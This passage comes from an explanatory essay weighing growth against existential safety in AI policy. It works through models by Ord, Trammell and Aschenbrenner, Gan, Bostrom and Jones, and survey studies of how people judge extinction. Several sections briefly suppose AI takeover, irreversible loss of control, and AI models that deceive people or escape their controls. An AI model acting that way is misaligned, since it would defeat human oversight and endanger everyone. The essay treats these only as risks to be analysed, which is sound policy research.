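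3 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion.

| If humanity sets out after | Share of today's reachable galaxies it could still reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | Only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group |

In absolute terms, humanity loses about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. Ord thinks the share matters more than the count. An improvement of one part in 5 billion in humanity's chance of setting out, the speed of its ships or the quality of what it does when it arrives would make up for a year's delay. In *The Precipice* he considers "a grand strategy of haste" and rejects it for this reason. A 20-year moratorium on AI would lose humanity one part in 250 million of the galaxies it could reach,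 and losing 1 per cent would take 50 million years. Bostrom's ratio is 10 million years of delay per percentage point of risk, so delay matters even less on these figures.

The figures in Ord's table depend on the expansion of space continuing to accelerate, as the standard cosmological model predicts. If the acceleration stopped, galaxies might not become unreachable. The table also leaves out the losses that many accelerationists care about most. Andreessen, for example, objects to delay because people will die waiting for cures.

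### Does the end date move?

In a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*, Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, offers a way to compare faster progress with greater safety. He draws a graph of how much value humanity produces per year, v(t), from now until the end of its history at time τ. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve:

V = ∫ v(t) dt, from 0 to τ

This treats a good year as equally valuable whenever it happens.

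Now imagine that everything people would have achieved arrives one year sooner. Humanity skips this year's level of value and moves straight to next year's. What it gains in return depends on why its history ends. If the end has a fixed date, because the Sun burns out or a large asteroid is on its way, humanity gets an extra year at the far end, when life may be much better. The change in value is roughly

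v(τ) − v(0)

But if the end comes from a dangerous technology, and people now invent that technology a year sooner too, humanity gains no extra year. It loses one year at today's level, so the change is −v(0). If value is 1 unit a year today and 1,000 at the end, bringing progress forward by a year gains 999 units when the end date is fixed and loses 1 when the end also comes a year sooner.

Neither result depends on how long the future lasts, but the value of reducing extinction risk depends on it heavily, because a lower risk raises the expected value of every later year. If the future lasts a million years and each year is worth about 1,000 units, a one-in-a-million improvement in humanity's chance of survival would be worth about 1,000 units. That is the same as the gain from advancing progress by a year with a fixed end date. Ord thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier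 to achieve, because advancing all progress by a year might take about as much effort as a year's work by everyone alive.

Ord's formulas cover other changes too:

| Change | If the end date is fixed | If the end date moves too |
|---|---|---|
| All progress arrives a year sooner | Gain the final year's value, lose this year's | Lose this year's value |
| All progress runs 1% faster for good | Gain about 1% of τ × (final value − average value) | Lose about 1% of the whole future |
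| The chance of survival rises by 1% of itself | Gain 1% of the whole future | Not applicable |
| Every future year is 1% better | Gain 1% of the whole future | Not applicable |

A discovery that someone else would have made later only makes progress happen earlier. It doesn't create the permanent speed-up in the second row, which an accelerationist could hope for and which is worth more the longer the future lasts. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so its first inventors probably didn't permanently change the speed of history. The same is likely true of advanced AI, because several companies are at a similar stage and another would get there if the leader stopped.

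### Cowen's case for growth

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, offers a much better argument for growth in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) than the one from thermodynamics. He cares about distant generations, as longtermists do, and thinks compound growth is the most reliable way to help them. An economy that grows at 3 per cent a year for two centuries ends up seven times as rich as one that grows at 2 per cent. Cowen therefore argues that societies should maximize the sustainable growth of what he calls "Wealth Plus", which includes ordinary income, leisure, unpaid work at home and the environment. He treats human rights as a nearly absolute limit on how they pursue it.

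The word "sustainable" brings his rule closer to maxipok. A policy that raised growth but made civilization more likely to collapse would fail his test, and he asks how to make civilization both richer and more stable.

Cowen expects a shorter future than most longtermists do. He has guessed that advanced civilization may have around 700 years left, and he doubts that people will settle the stars. A year's progress matters far more if the future is that short. If the end date is fixed and most of those centuries are far better than today, bringing progress forward by a year would be worth about as much as raising humanity's chance of survival by one part in 700, compared with one part in a million for a million-year future. But if people end civilization with a weapon they haven't yet invented, faster growth could bring that end closer, which would remove much of the benefit of earlier progress.

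### Growing out of danger

Growth might also make survival more likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that people who care only about long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. Philip Trammell is an economist at Oxford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm.

Their simplest model makes the yearly risk of catastrophe, δ, depend on the level of technology, A. Humanity passes through each level once, and spends less time there if progress is fast:

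total risk = ∫ δ(A) / (speed of progress at A) dA

The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−total risk). If a dangerous stage has a risk of 0.2 per cent a year, the chance of a catastrophe during it is 9.5 per cent if it lasts 50 years and 4.9 per cent if people get through it in 25. If they stop advancing halfway through and the yearly risk stays the same, their chance of surviving the next thousand years is about 14 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

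This works only if more advanced technology eventually makes the world very safe. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and growth can only make it happen sooner or later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a reason why risk might fall, which is that safety is a luxury. In the second model,

δ = constant × A^α × x^β

where x is the share of possible consumption that people keep instead of giving it up for safety. When people are poor, they give up nothing, and risk rises with technology. As they get richer, another unit of consumption means less to them and staying alive means more, so they sacrifice a growing share for safety. Risk rises, peaks and falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

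Humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if two conditions hold. Using all the gains from new technology for safety must be enough to lower the risk (β > α), and each doubling of income must add less to people's welfare than the one before, as economists often assume it does. Thorstad had criticized Aschenbrenner's earlier model for tying danger to consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their new model avoids this problem because it has technology itself add to the danger.

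In their simulation, which could be taken to begin in 1949, the risk today is about 0.1 per cent a year and peaks in about 25 years. The chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, which is a large gain if the future is long.

### When faster growth doesn't help

Accelerationists would like much of this model, but it assumes that all technologies speed up together. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexamples, protective policies and tools improve on a fixed schedule while people speed up everything else. The acceleration reduces humanity's chance of surviving forever from a positive number to zero. If AI makes models more capable much faster than it makes them controllable, the world could be in a similar position.

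The source of the danger matters too. So far, the risk has come from living with a given level of technology, as people live with nuclear weapons. It could instead come from each new discovery, like an experiment that might blow up the laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this by making risk depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. The total risk from a given stretch of progress is then proportional to

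speed^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, each experiment is equally dangerous whether or not others happen at the same time, so doubling the speed doesn't change the total risk, though stopping before the dangerous experiments would. The economist Charles Jones's models of AI risk have this feature. If ζ is 2, perhaps because rushed experiments are more dangerous, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. Good policy can offset some of this effect, since protection such as disease monitoring covers many experiments at once.

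Their second model also depends on good policy to lower risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that their work is not an argument against regulation, because growth lowers risk in the model partly by leading people to regulate severely sooner. They single out Andreessen's manifesto as possibly opposing the sacrifices of such regulation on grounds that their paper doesn't support. An accelerationist who uses the model should therefore welcome strict rules on dangerous technologies, but Verdon mostly does not.

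Commenters on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion of the model, doubted that it fits AI, because if risk is low today and will peak at a very high level, growth takes humanity toward a peak it may not survive. They also noted that society could spend more on safety without slowing growth. That seems right, and spending more on safety is often a better first choice than slowing everything down.

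In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". A post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen co-founded, called the paper "self-recommending" (*Existential Risk and Growth*, 2025). But if there is a safest rate, growth can also be too fast, and people would have to know that rate before they could aim for it.

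### What a delay to AI could achieve

AI probably poses risks both from existing systems and from the next discovery. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that already has an AI able to automate software engineering and is working towards one that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. Each month of running a powerful model brings some risk, and so does training a stronger one. Slowing down adds months of running risky models and doesn't by itself make the next training run safer, so a delay is worthwhile only if it produces useful safety research.

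Gan takes the main assumptions from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the laboratory reaches its goal in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. In Gan's alternative plan, the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original schedule up to a year late. Because its computing power quadruples in a year, it can then match its original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the computers this frees for safety. If safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the risk falls to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have got from the laboratory's services over five years.

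On these assumptions, the harm from delay is tiny compared with the benefit. Gan's plan also has to keep the monthly risk below about 1 per cent and delay no stage of development by more than a year, so that a rival doesn't catch up. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, no plan could meet both limits. A longtermist with millions of years to spare could respond to weak safety research by waiting longer, but a government with a rival a year behind might not be able to.

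### Futures between the best and the worst

Some longtermists now think that maxipok is too narrow, even if safety does matter more than speed. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, give an example in which terrorists could kill everyone with engineered diseases. A strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero. But it would also reduce moral and cultural diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilization 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. Maxipok recommends the government, because it makes catastrophe less likely. MacAskill and Assadi divide an action's effect into two parts:

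change in expected value = (P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K)

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the value of the future if people do avoid it. P′ and K′ are the same quantities after the action. With K set at 1, the world government's effect is

0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04

so it makes the future worse on average. It would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5 per cent.

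Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either close to the best or close to worthless, because people could then gain little by improving a future that was already good. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy, and they consider three reasons to believe it:

- Any reasonably good civilization might gradually become one of the best. But an immortal dictator could learn what was good and not care, or could avoid finding out.
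- There might be a limit to how good a future can be, so that a happy, peaceful world of 100 billion people would already be near it. But there seems to be no similar limit to suffering. If there are 10²² star systems within reach, even a minuscule chance of filling them with misery could outweigh the good, and human extinction might look desirable. Maxipok clearly doesn't recommend that.
- The best use of resources might be a thousand times better than most others, so that any civilization that missed it would be nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are unsure about this. But if different groups controlled different stars and only some used them well, the total value could still fall anywhere in between.

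They also think that some values or institutions are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. They therefore argue that longtermists should work on "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Their examples include the rights of digital minds and the division of resources in space. They suggest a temporary ban on claiming other star systems and treaties that expire unless governments renew them.

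This criticism weakens maxipok but gives little support to growth maximization. In Ord's million-year future, improving every year by 0.1 per cent would be worth about as much as bringing all progress forward by a thousand years. The criticism does give accelerationists a better argument against global control of AI, because a mildly oppressive government could do more harm than it prevented even if it fell short of an existential catastrophe.

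Readers raised several objections to the paper. One said that maxipok is a rule of thumb, as Bostrom had made clear, and that MacAskill and Assadi had replaced it with something much stricter. This reader argued that a critique should test whether maxipok is better guidance than other simple rules, not just show that it sometimes fails. The reader also suspected that most of what could permanently spoil the future would destroy over 90 per cent of its value, so following maxipok would already mean preventing it.

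Another reader argued that dividing space among a vast number of groups would support Dichotomy, because their good and bad choices would average out. Surviving until the division would then matter most. Someone else pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to destroy the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. This is probably the best practical argument for maxipok. But it doesn't help with the world government example, where governments would have to choose an institution to prevent the catastrophe.

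A reader of *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, complained that nobody knows how to reduce existential risk. Some people want to stop AI, while others want to solve its safety problems before less careful developers build it. The complaint is fair, but it applies to the alternatives too. Growth maximizers don't know which policies would prevent a collapse, and people who want to improve a galactic civilization's values know even less about how to do it.

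### Choosing what to speed up

Many people would rather change the order in which technologies arrive than speed up or slow down everything. In 2002 Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. Ord's framework supports this approach because bringing all progress forward by a year gains little, while faster progress in defensive technology or collective wisdom could raise the chance of survival, and so the expected value of the whole future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly say that supporting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens could do more for safety than changing the overall speed of research.

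The same research is often both useful and harmful. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that people could never permanently separate the two. He also wrote that prohibiting technology was "contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age", and that attempts to keep military science secret succeeded for perhaps five years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats that delay as somewhat encouraging, since even a few years of differential development could be valuable if transformative AI is coming soon. Five years is more than three times as long as the whole of Gan's scenario.

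Buterin's d/acc turns the idea into a programme that accelerationists can support. In his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", he argued that people tend to live more freely where defence is easier than attack, as in mountainous Switzerland. He wants to accelerate technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and tools that help people judge what they read online. This addresses longtermists' fear of catastrophe. It also addresses Verdon's fear of concentrated power, because individuals and small groups can use many of these technologies themselves.

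Better defences would probably help most with pandemics and cyberattacks. It is less clear that they would stop an AI more capable than the people using them, and Buterin seems to agree. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he proposed making people liable for harm their AI causes. If that weren't enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need weekly permission from several international bodies to keep running. The permission would cover every machine or none, so nobody could switch off only their rivals. This position is very different from Verdon's, even though both men call themselves accelerationists.

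### Facts that would favour each rule

The two rules often recommend the same thing. Cheaper solar panels or a faster vaccine factory would make people richer and probably safer as well. When the rules conflict, as they may over AI, the answer depends largely on these facts:

| Question | Growth first if | Safety first if |
|---|---|---|
| How long could civilization last? | A few centuries | Millions of years |
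| What is likely to end it? | Something with a fixed date | A technology that people could invent sooner |
| Where does most of the danger come from? | Technology the world already has | The next discoveries |
| What would faster growth speed up? | Protection at least as much as danger | Mainly danger |
| What would a delay achieve? | Nothing that makes AI safer | Much better control of AI |

For AI, the evidence on the second and third questions favours safety. The systems people fear most don't exist yet, and building them sooner would also bring forward any disaster they cause. The fourth question is harder, because AI can speed up both safety research and the development of more powerful AI. Nobody knows how long civilization could last, but anyone who thinks it has even a small chance of lasting millions of years has a strong reason to protect it.

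The last question is the easiest to investigate. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, and nobody can measure it directly. But laboratories could set aside computing power for a few months of safety work, then let outsiders test whether the models had become less likely to deceive people or escape their controls. If several trials found no improvement, a short pause would be hard to justify, and longtermists would have to argue for a much longer one.

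## How much risk of extinction each view accepts

Even if a pause made AI safer, some danger would remain, and people would have to decide how much to accept. If one of the options were safe, anyone who thinks a galaxy is at stake should accept hardly any. But when every option could lose the galaxy, its value is little help in choosing among them.

### Racing or slowing down

Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing to build advanced AI carries a 10 per cent chance of an AI takeover and a 1 per cent chance of permanent stagnation. Slowing down cuts the chance of a takeover to 5 per cent but raises the chance of stagnation to 4 per cent, because the authorities might never lift their limits. If both failures are worth nothing, the chance of a good future is 89 per cent with racing and 91 per cent with slowing down, so under maxipok, slowing down is the better choice.

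But a takeover might not lose everything. Let V be the value of a good human future, and suppose an AI civilization would keep a share s of it. The expected values are then

racing: (0.89 + 0.10s)V

slowing down: (0.91 + 0.05s)V

and racing is better once s exceeds 0.4. Yudkowsky and Soares expect s to be close to zero. Someone who expected AI systems to fill the galaxy with happy minds might put it near 1 and choose to race, which is roughly what Hendrycks fears from utilitarians in AI companies.

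Stagnation might keep some value too. If it keeps a share u, racing wins only when

s > 0.4 + 0.6u

Counting future lives on a cosmic scale greatly lowers u. A billion people living comfortably on Earth for a billion years would amount to 10¹⁶ lives, which many people would call a success. But that is only one hundred-millionth of the 10²⁴ lives in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate. Someone who values the future by the number of lives therefore sets u at almost zero. They treat a pleasant civilization that never leaves Earth as nearly as bad as extinction, and accept more risk of a takeover to avoid it. By contrast, someone who thinks such a civilization would keep half of what matters would race only if s were above 0.7.

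V appears in both expected values and cancels out, so the choice is the same whether the future holds ten billion lives or 10²⁴. V matters only when people weigh the future against losses today. If slowing down delays cures and C people die as a result, it is still the better choice (with s and u at zero) as long as 0.02V is greater than C. With 10²⁴ future lives, 0.02V is 2 × 10²², more than two trillion times the number of people now alive, so no number of deaths among them could change the answer. But if s is 0.5, racing comes out ahead by 0.005V, which is also too large for any loss to people now alive to outweigh.

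With 10²⁴ lives to come, a difference of one in 100 trillion in the chance of a good future outweighs everybody on Earth. Cosmic stakes therefore make a person nearly indifferent to how much a policy harms living people, whether the policy is cautious or reckless. They don't determine which kind of policy that person favors.

They also don't set a maximum acceptable risk, since that depends on the alternative. If slowing down were certain to end in worthless stagnation, a longtermist who maximized expected value would have to race even with a 99 per cent chance of a takeover. Verdon's "accelerate or die", taken literally, implies the same. In practice, he and the longtermists disagree more about which path is risky than about how much risk is tolerable.

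### If only existing people count

Bostrom noted in "Astronomical Waste" in 2003 that concern for existing people favours speed, and he has since worked out how much risk those people should accept for it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, went well, he thinks it could produce medicine that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

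(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, the condition becomes (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit is 33 per cent. In general, launching is worthwhile when

x < 1 − (q₀m₁) / (q₁m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life afterwards were twice as good, even the 20-year gain would justify a 67 per cent risk.

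Bostrom rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette because about 170,000 people die every day. He compares it instead to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Even if a successful launch had only a one in ten chance of giving people 1,400 years of life and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, the limit on acceptable extinction risk would still be 77 per cent.

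The highest acceptable risk of extinction depends much more on how people value extra centuries. Bostrom says that few would stake their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left. To allow for this, one of his models makes each extra year worth a little less than the one before. In a simple version, a life of L years is worth L^(1 − γ). With his γ of 0.26, the limit falls only from 97 to 93 per cent. If γ were 0.9, it would be 30 per cent.

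### What waiting changes

These limits apply to someone who must launch now or never, but most people who want caution propose to wait. Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate r, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). Bostrom shows that life expectancy is highest if people launch after

t = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years, or immediately if that comes out negative. In other words, they should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). After that, ordinary deaths during another year's wait would cost more than the extra safety was worth. The table applies his formula to two starting risks.

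| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | None |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.0 year |

People don't need to wait long if safety research is quick, but if it is very slow, too many of them would die before it helped.

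The same reasoning gives a very different answer for someone who cares about the whole future. Their reason not to wait is the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, which is much smaller than a person's yearly chance of dying. Trammell and Aschenbrenner put today's existential risk at about 0.1 per cent a year in their simulation. If a successful launch removed that danger for good and safety research cut AI risk by 10 per cent a year, people should wait until AI risk fell to 0.9 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, that would take 38 years. Someone who counts only existing people could therefore accept a 19 per cent risk of extinction, while someone who also counts everyone who might follow could accept only 0.9 per cent, even if they agreed on every fact about AI. A longtermist who thought the other dangers were ten times as great would launch when AI risk was nearly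 9 per cent.

Bostrom also drops the assumption that safety research proceeds at a steady pace. He expects it to go fastest after a laboratory has a system capable of superintelligence but before it deploys the system widely, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help with their work. In many of his scenarios, the best pause comes at that point and lasts from a few months to a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also says laboratories should test the system repeatedly and use the results to decide when to launch.

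A cure for ageing that didn't require superintelligence would justify waiting much longer. Bostrom thinks that if people became confident that the rate of ageing would drop by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years' time, since most of them would still be alive. Anyone who wants to slow AI therefore has a good reason to fund research on ageing.

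### Bostrom's limits and Häggström's reply

Bostrom counts only existing people and leaves future generations for later work. He also sets aside digital minds and other matters he considers "arcane", and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Nobody controls the date of superintelligence, and a badly designed pause could push research into secret military projects or turn into a permanent ban. He notes that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. His formula assumes that life after a successful launch would be worth living, so it leaves out futures where an AI, or whoever controls it, makes people's lives worse than death.

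The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. As an existing person, he cares about future generations, but Bostrom's model gives that concern no weight. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, and Bostrom has none showing that people would accept a 97 per cent chance.

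Häggström accuses Bostrom of making a sweeping case for speed while leaving himself a way to deny that he recommends it. The charge is only partly fair, because the paper's subtitle limits it to "existing people". But the abstract opens with the comparison to surgery without mentioning that limit, and a hurried reader could easily miss it.

Häggström's objection about consent is harder to answer. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, and a failed operation kills at most that patient. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. In an earlier paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he conceded that giving each person a veto would stop almost any large project, and asked for democratic consent instead. He thinks such consent would require an election mainly about AI risk with well-informed voters, and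 no country has held one.

The same paper discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a person's "Faust parameter", the highest chance of AI causing human extinction that they would accept. Aaronson would accept 2 per cent, because AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49 per cent.

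Häggström is sympathetic to longtermism but now considers it an "impractical detour" in arguing for action on AI, because the people AI might kill by 2030 include all his readers. Many longtermists would agree. Someone who expects a 20 per cent chance of dying with their family already has enough reason to object without considering 10²⁴ descendants.

### How much risk is wealth worth?

Andreessen and other accelerationists promise greater wealth as well as longer lives. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction that wealth would justify. Jones, an economist at Stanford, first imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, with a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everybody. People should keep using it until

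(value of a year of life) / (a year's consumption) = (growth rate) / (yearly risk)

Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so the left side is now about 6, while the right side is 10. As people get richer, staying alive becomes more valuable relative to buying more things, so the left side rises until they should stop.

How quickly it rises depends on γ, the number economists use for how fast extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, and people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent instead of 1,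 the right side would be 5, and they should never switch the AI on, even if γ is 1.

The number of people and the discount rate cancel out of this model, much as V does in the choice between racing and slowing down. Everyone shares both the growth and the danger, so a larger population increases both sides of the comparison.

In a second model, people face the whole risk when they first adopt the AI. The table shows the highest risk they should accept. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year.

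| γ | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI makes consumption infinite at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth isn't worth much risk, because there is a limit to how good consumption can make a person's life. If γ is 2, an average American is already six-sevenths of the way to that limit. Jones thinks values above 1 are more plausible, partly because a value of 1 or less would justify any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds that with values above 1, society should tolerate very little existential risk however much AI accelerates growth.

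Longer lives change the result because they don't lose value in the same way. A person can die of cancer or be killed by AI, so a lower risk of one can offset a higher risk of the other. Jones's figures therefore support the accelerationists' promise of cures much more than their promise of riches.

Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on what AI brings. If it brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, as a longtermist would expect. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent in one of Jones's examples, even with γ at 3, because every later generation would live longer too. This result assumes that people who turn AI down now will never get those longer lives. Like Bostrom's 97 per cent, it is of little use for judging a 20-year delay. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait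 while safety research lowers the risk.

Concern for existing people can also justify spending a great deal on that research. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones uses the standard American estimate that preventing one death is worth about $10 million. Removing a 1 per cent chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person. Nobody knows how much safety spending would achieve, so he ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. On average, the best amount to spend was 8 per cent of GDP, even without counting future generations. In a third of the simulations, the best amount was zero because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective.

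### Tiny chances of enormous value

Bostrom's and Jones's models involve risks large enough for anyone to take seriously. Cosmic stakes can also give weight to chances that most people would ignore. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, shows how this goes wrong in a dialogue between the philosopher Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger claims to have magic powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life in exchange for Pascal's wallet, which is worth one happy day. Pascal thinks the chance that the man will deliver is one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is therefore

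1,000 quadrillion / 10 quadrillion = 100 days

for the price of one, and Pascal hands over the wallet. Anyone who simply maximizes expected value is open to this trick, because a stranger can always promise more. An accelerationist could use it to defend a reckless project that might just speed humanity to the stars, and a longtermist could use it to defend a ban that would almost certainly do nothing.

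Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why it is hard to simply ignore such small chances. In their example, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9 per cent of the time. He then offers a hundred years with a chance 0.1 per cent lower, and so on. Each trade seems good, but after 50,000 of them your ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

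There are only three ways out, and Beckstead and Thomas find all of them unpleasant:

- You can accept every trade. They call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as the fanaticism that Greaves and MacAskill worry about. The same attitude would make you prefer the faintest chance of an infinite reward to any finite good.
- You can refuse at some point. They call this timidity, and it means that no prize, however large, would justify one more slight increase in risk.
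- You can say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first. Then "better than" no longer puts the options in a consistent order.

The most natural defence of timidity is that value has a ceiling, as welfare does in Jones's model when γ is 2. Beckstead and Thomas think a ceiling is less plausible for the number of good lives than for one person's pleasures. A ceiling also has the strange consequence that what people should do about AI could depend on what happened in another galaxy long ago. If distant civilizations had already brought the universe close to the ceiling, saving ours would add very little.

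Ignoring every chance below some threshold also has a practical problem. If a million projects each had a one in a million chance of destroying the world, and everyone dismissed their own project's chance as negligible, the chance that at least one project would destroy the world would be 63 per cent.

Even so, a government has no excuse for ignoring a 5 or 10 per cent risk, which is far from tiny. The objection applies more strongly to a small donor, whose chance of preventing a catastrophe Greaves and MacAskill put at one in ten billion. It also gives people a reason to distrust any argument in which a difference of one in 100 trillion outweighs everyone alive. Someone could accept the objection and still choose to slow down in the invented example, because doing so improves the chance of a good future by two percentage points, but they would have to consider any harm the delay would do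 to people alive today.

### What people say about extinction

Psychologists have tested whether thinking about a long, good future changes how people judge extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, asking people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity and one that kills everybody. Most participants ranked these in that order, from best to worst, but Parfit's question was whether the gap between the first and second outcomes is bigger than the gap between the second and third. Someone who thinks mainly about the victims will say the first gap is bigger because it contains more deaths, while someone who thinks about the lost future will say the second is, because humanity could recover from losing 80 per cent of its people.

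The researchers reminded some participants that humanity could have a long future if it survived. They told others that survivors would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows how many considered the second gap bigger, among those who had ranked the three outcomes as expected.

| Participants | No prompt | Reminded of the long-term future | Told it would be a utopia |
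|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | Not tested | 77% |
| People whose top cause was existential risk | 86% | Not tested | 95% |

People respond to the prospect of a cosmic future, most strongly when it is a good one. Among British respondents given no prompt, the figure rose from 23 to 44 per cent when the victims were zebras instead of humans. This suggests that sympathy for the people killed usually holds the public's attention. The finding also bears on Jones's model, which treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and that their view could lower the risk society should accept.

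The participants devoted to existential risk are the study's closest match to a sample of longtermists. Schubert and colleagues recruited them through an effective altruist newsletter and social media groups, and only 65 of them answered the question about the gaps. They may have taken up the cause because they already judged extinction uniquely bad, or they may have learned that judgement there. The researchers did not recruit accelerationists as a group, so the study can't show whether the same picture of the future leads accelerationists to a different judgement.

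People may call for action at a lower risk of extinction without wanting to devote more resources to preventing it. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. The median answer was 20 per cent. Others had first answered the same question about a risk to a city of a million people, which made the larger stakes more vivid, and their median for extinction was 9.5 per cent. Yet both groups divided limited resources between preventing extinction and causes such as healthcare and education in almost the same way.

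In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues gave people 10 to 15 minutes of training in how to multiply the chance of a disaster by the harm it would do. The training didn't make them give extinction a higher priority either, though it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 per cent. A short lesson is a weak test of what years in a longtermist or accelerationist community might do, but the results count against the idea that people would give extinction a higher priority if they just heard the numbers.

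Schubert's and Coleman's teams measured opinions. They didn't ask how much extinction risk people would accept in return for a longer life or a civilization among the stars, and they didn't study whether people give up money or delay products to reduce that risk. The critics' evidence about the people who build AI is mostly individual histories, such as Musk and Altman warning about AI and then founding OpenAI. A belief in cosmic stakes could explain that, but so could ambition, or the fear that someone less careful would build advanced AI first. Comparing decisions inside AI companies would be more informative, for instance whether employees who believe in astronomical stakes are more or less willing than their colleagues to hold back a model that has failed a safety test.
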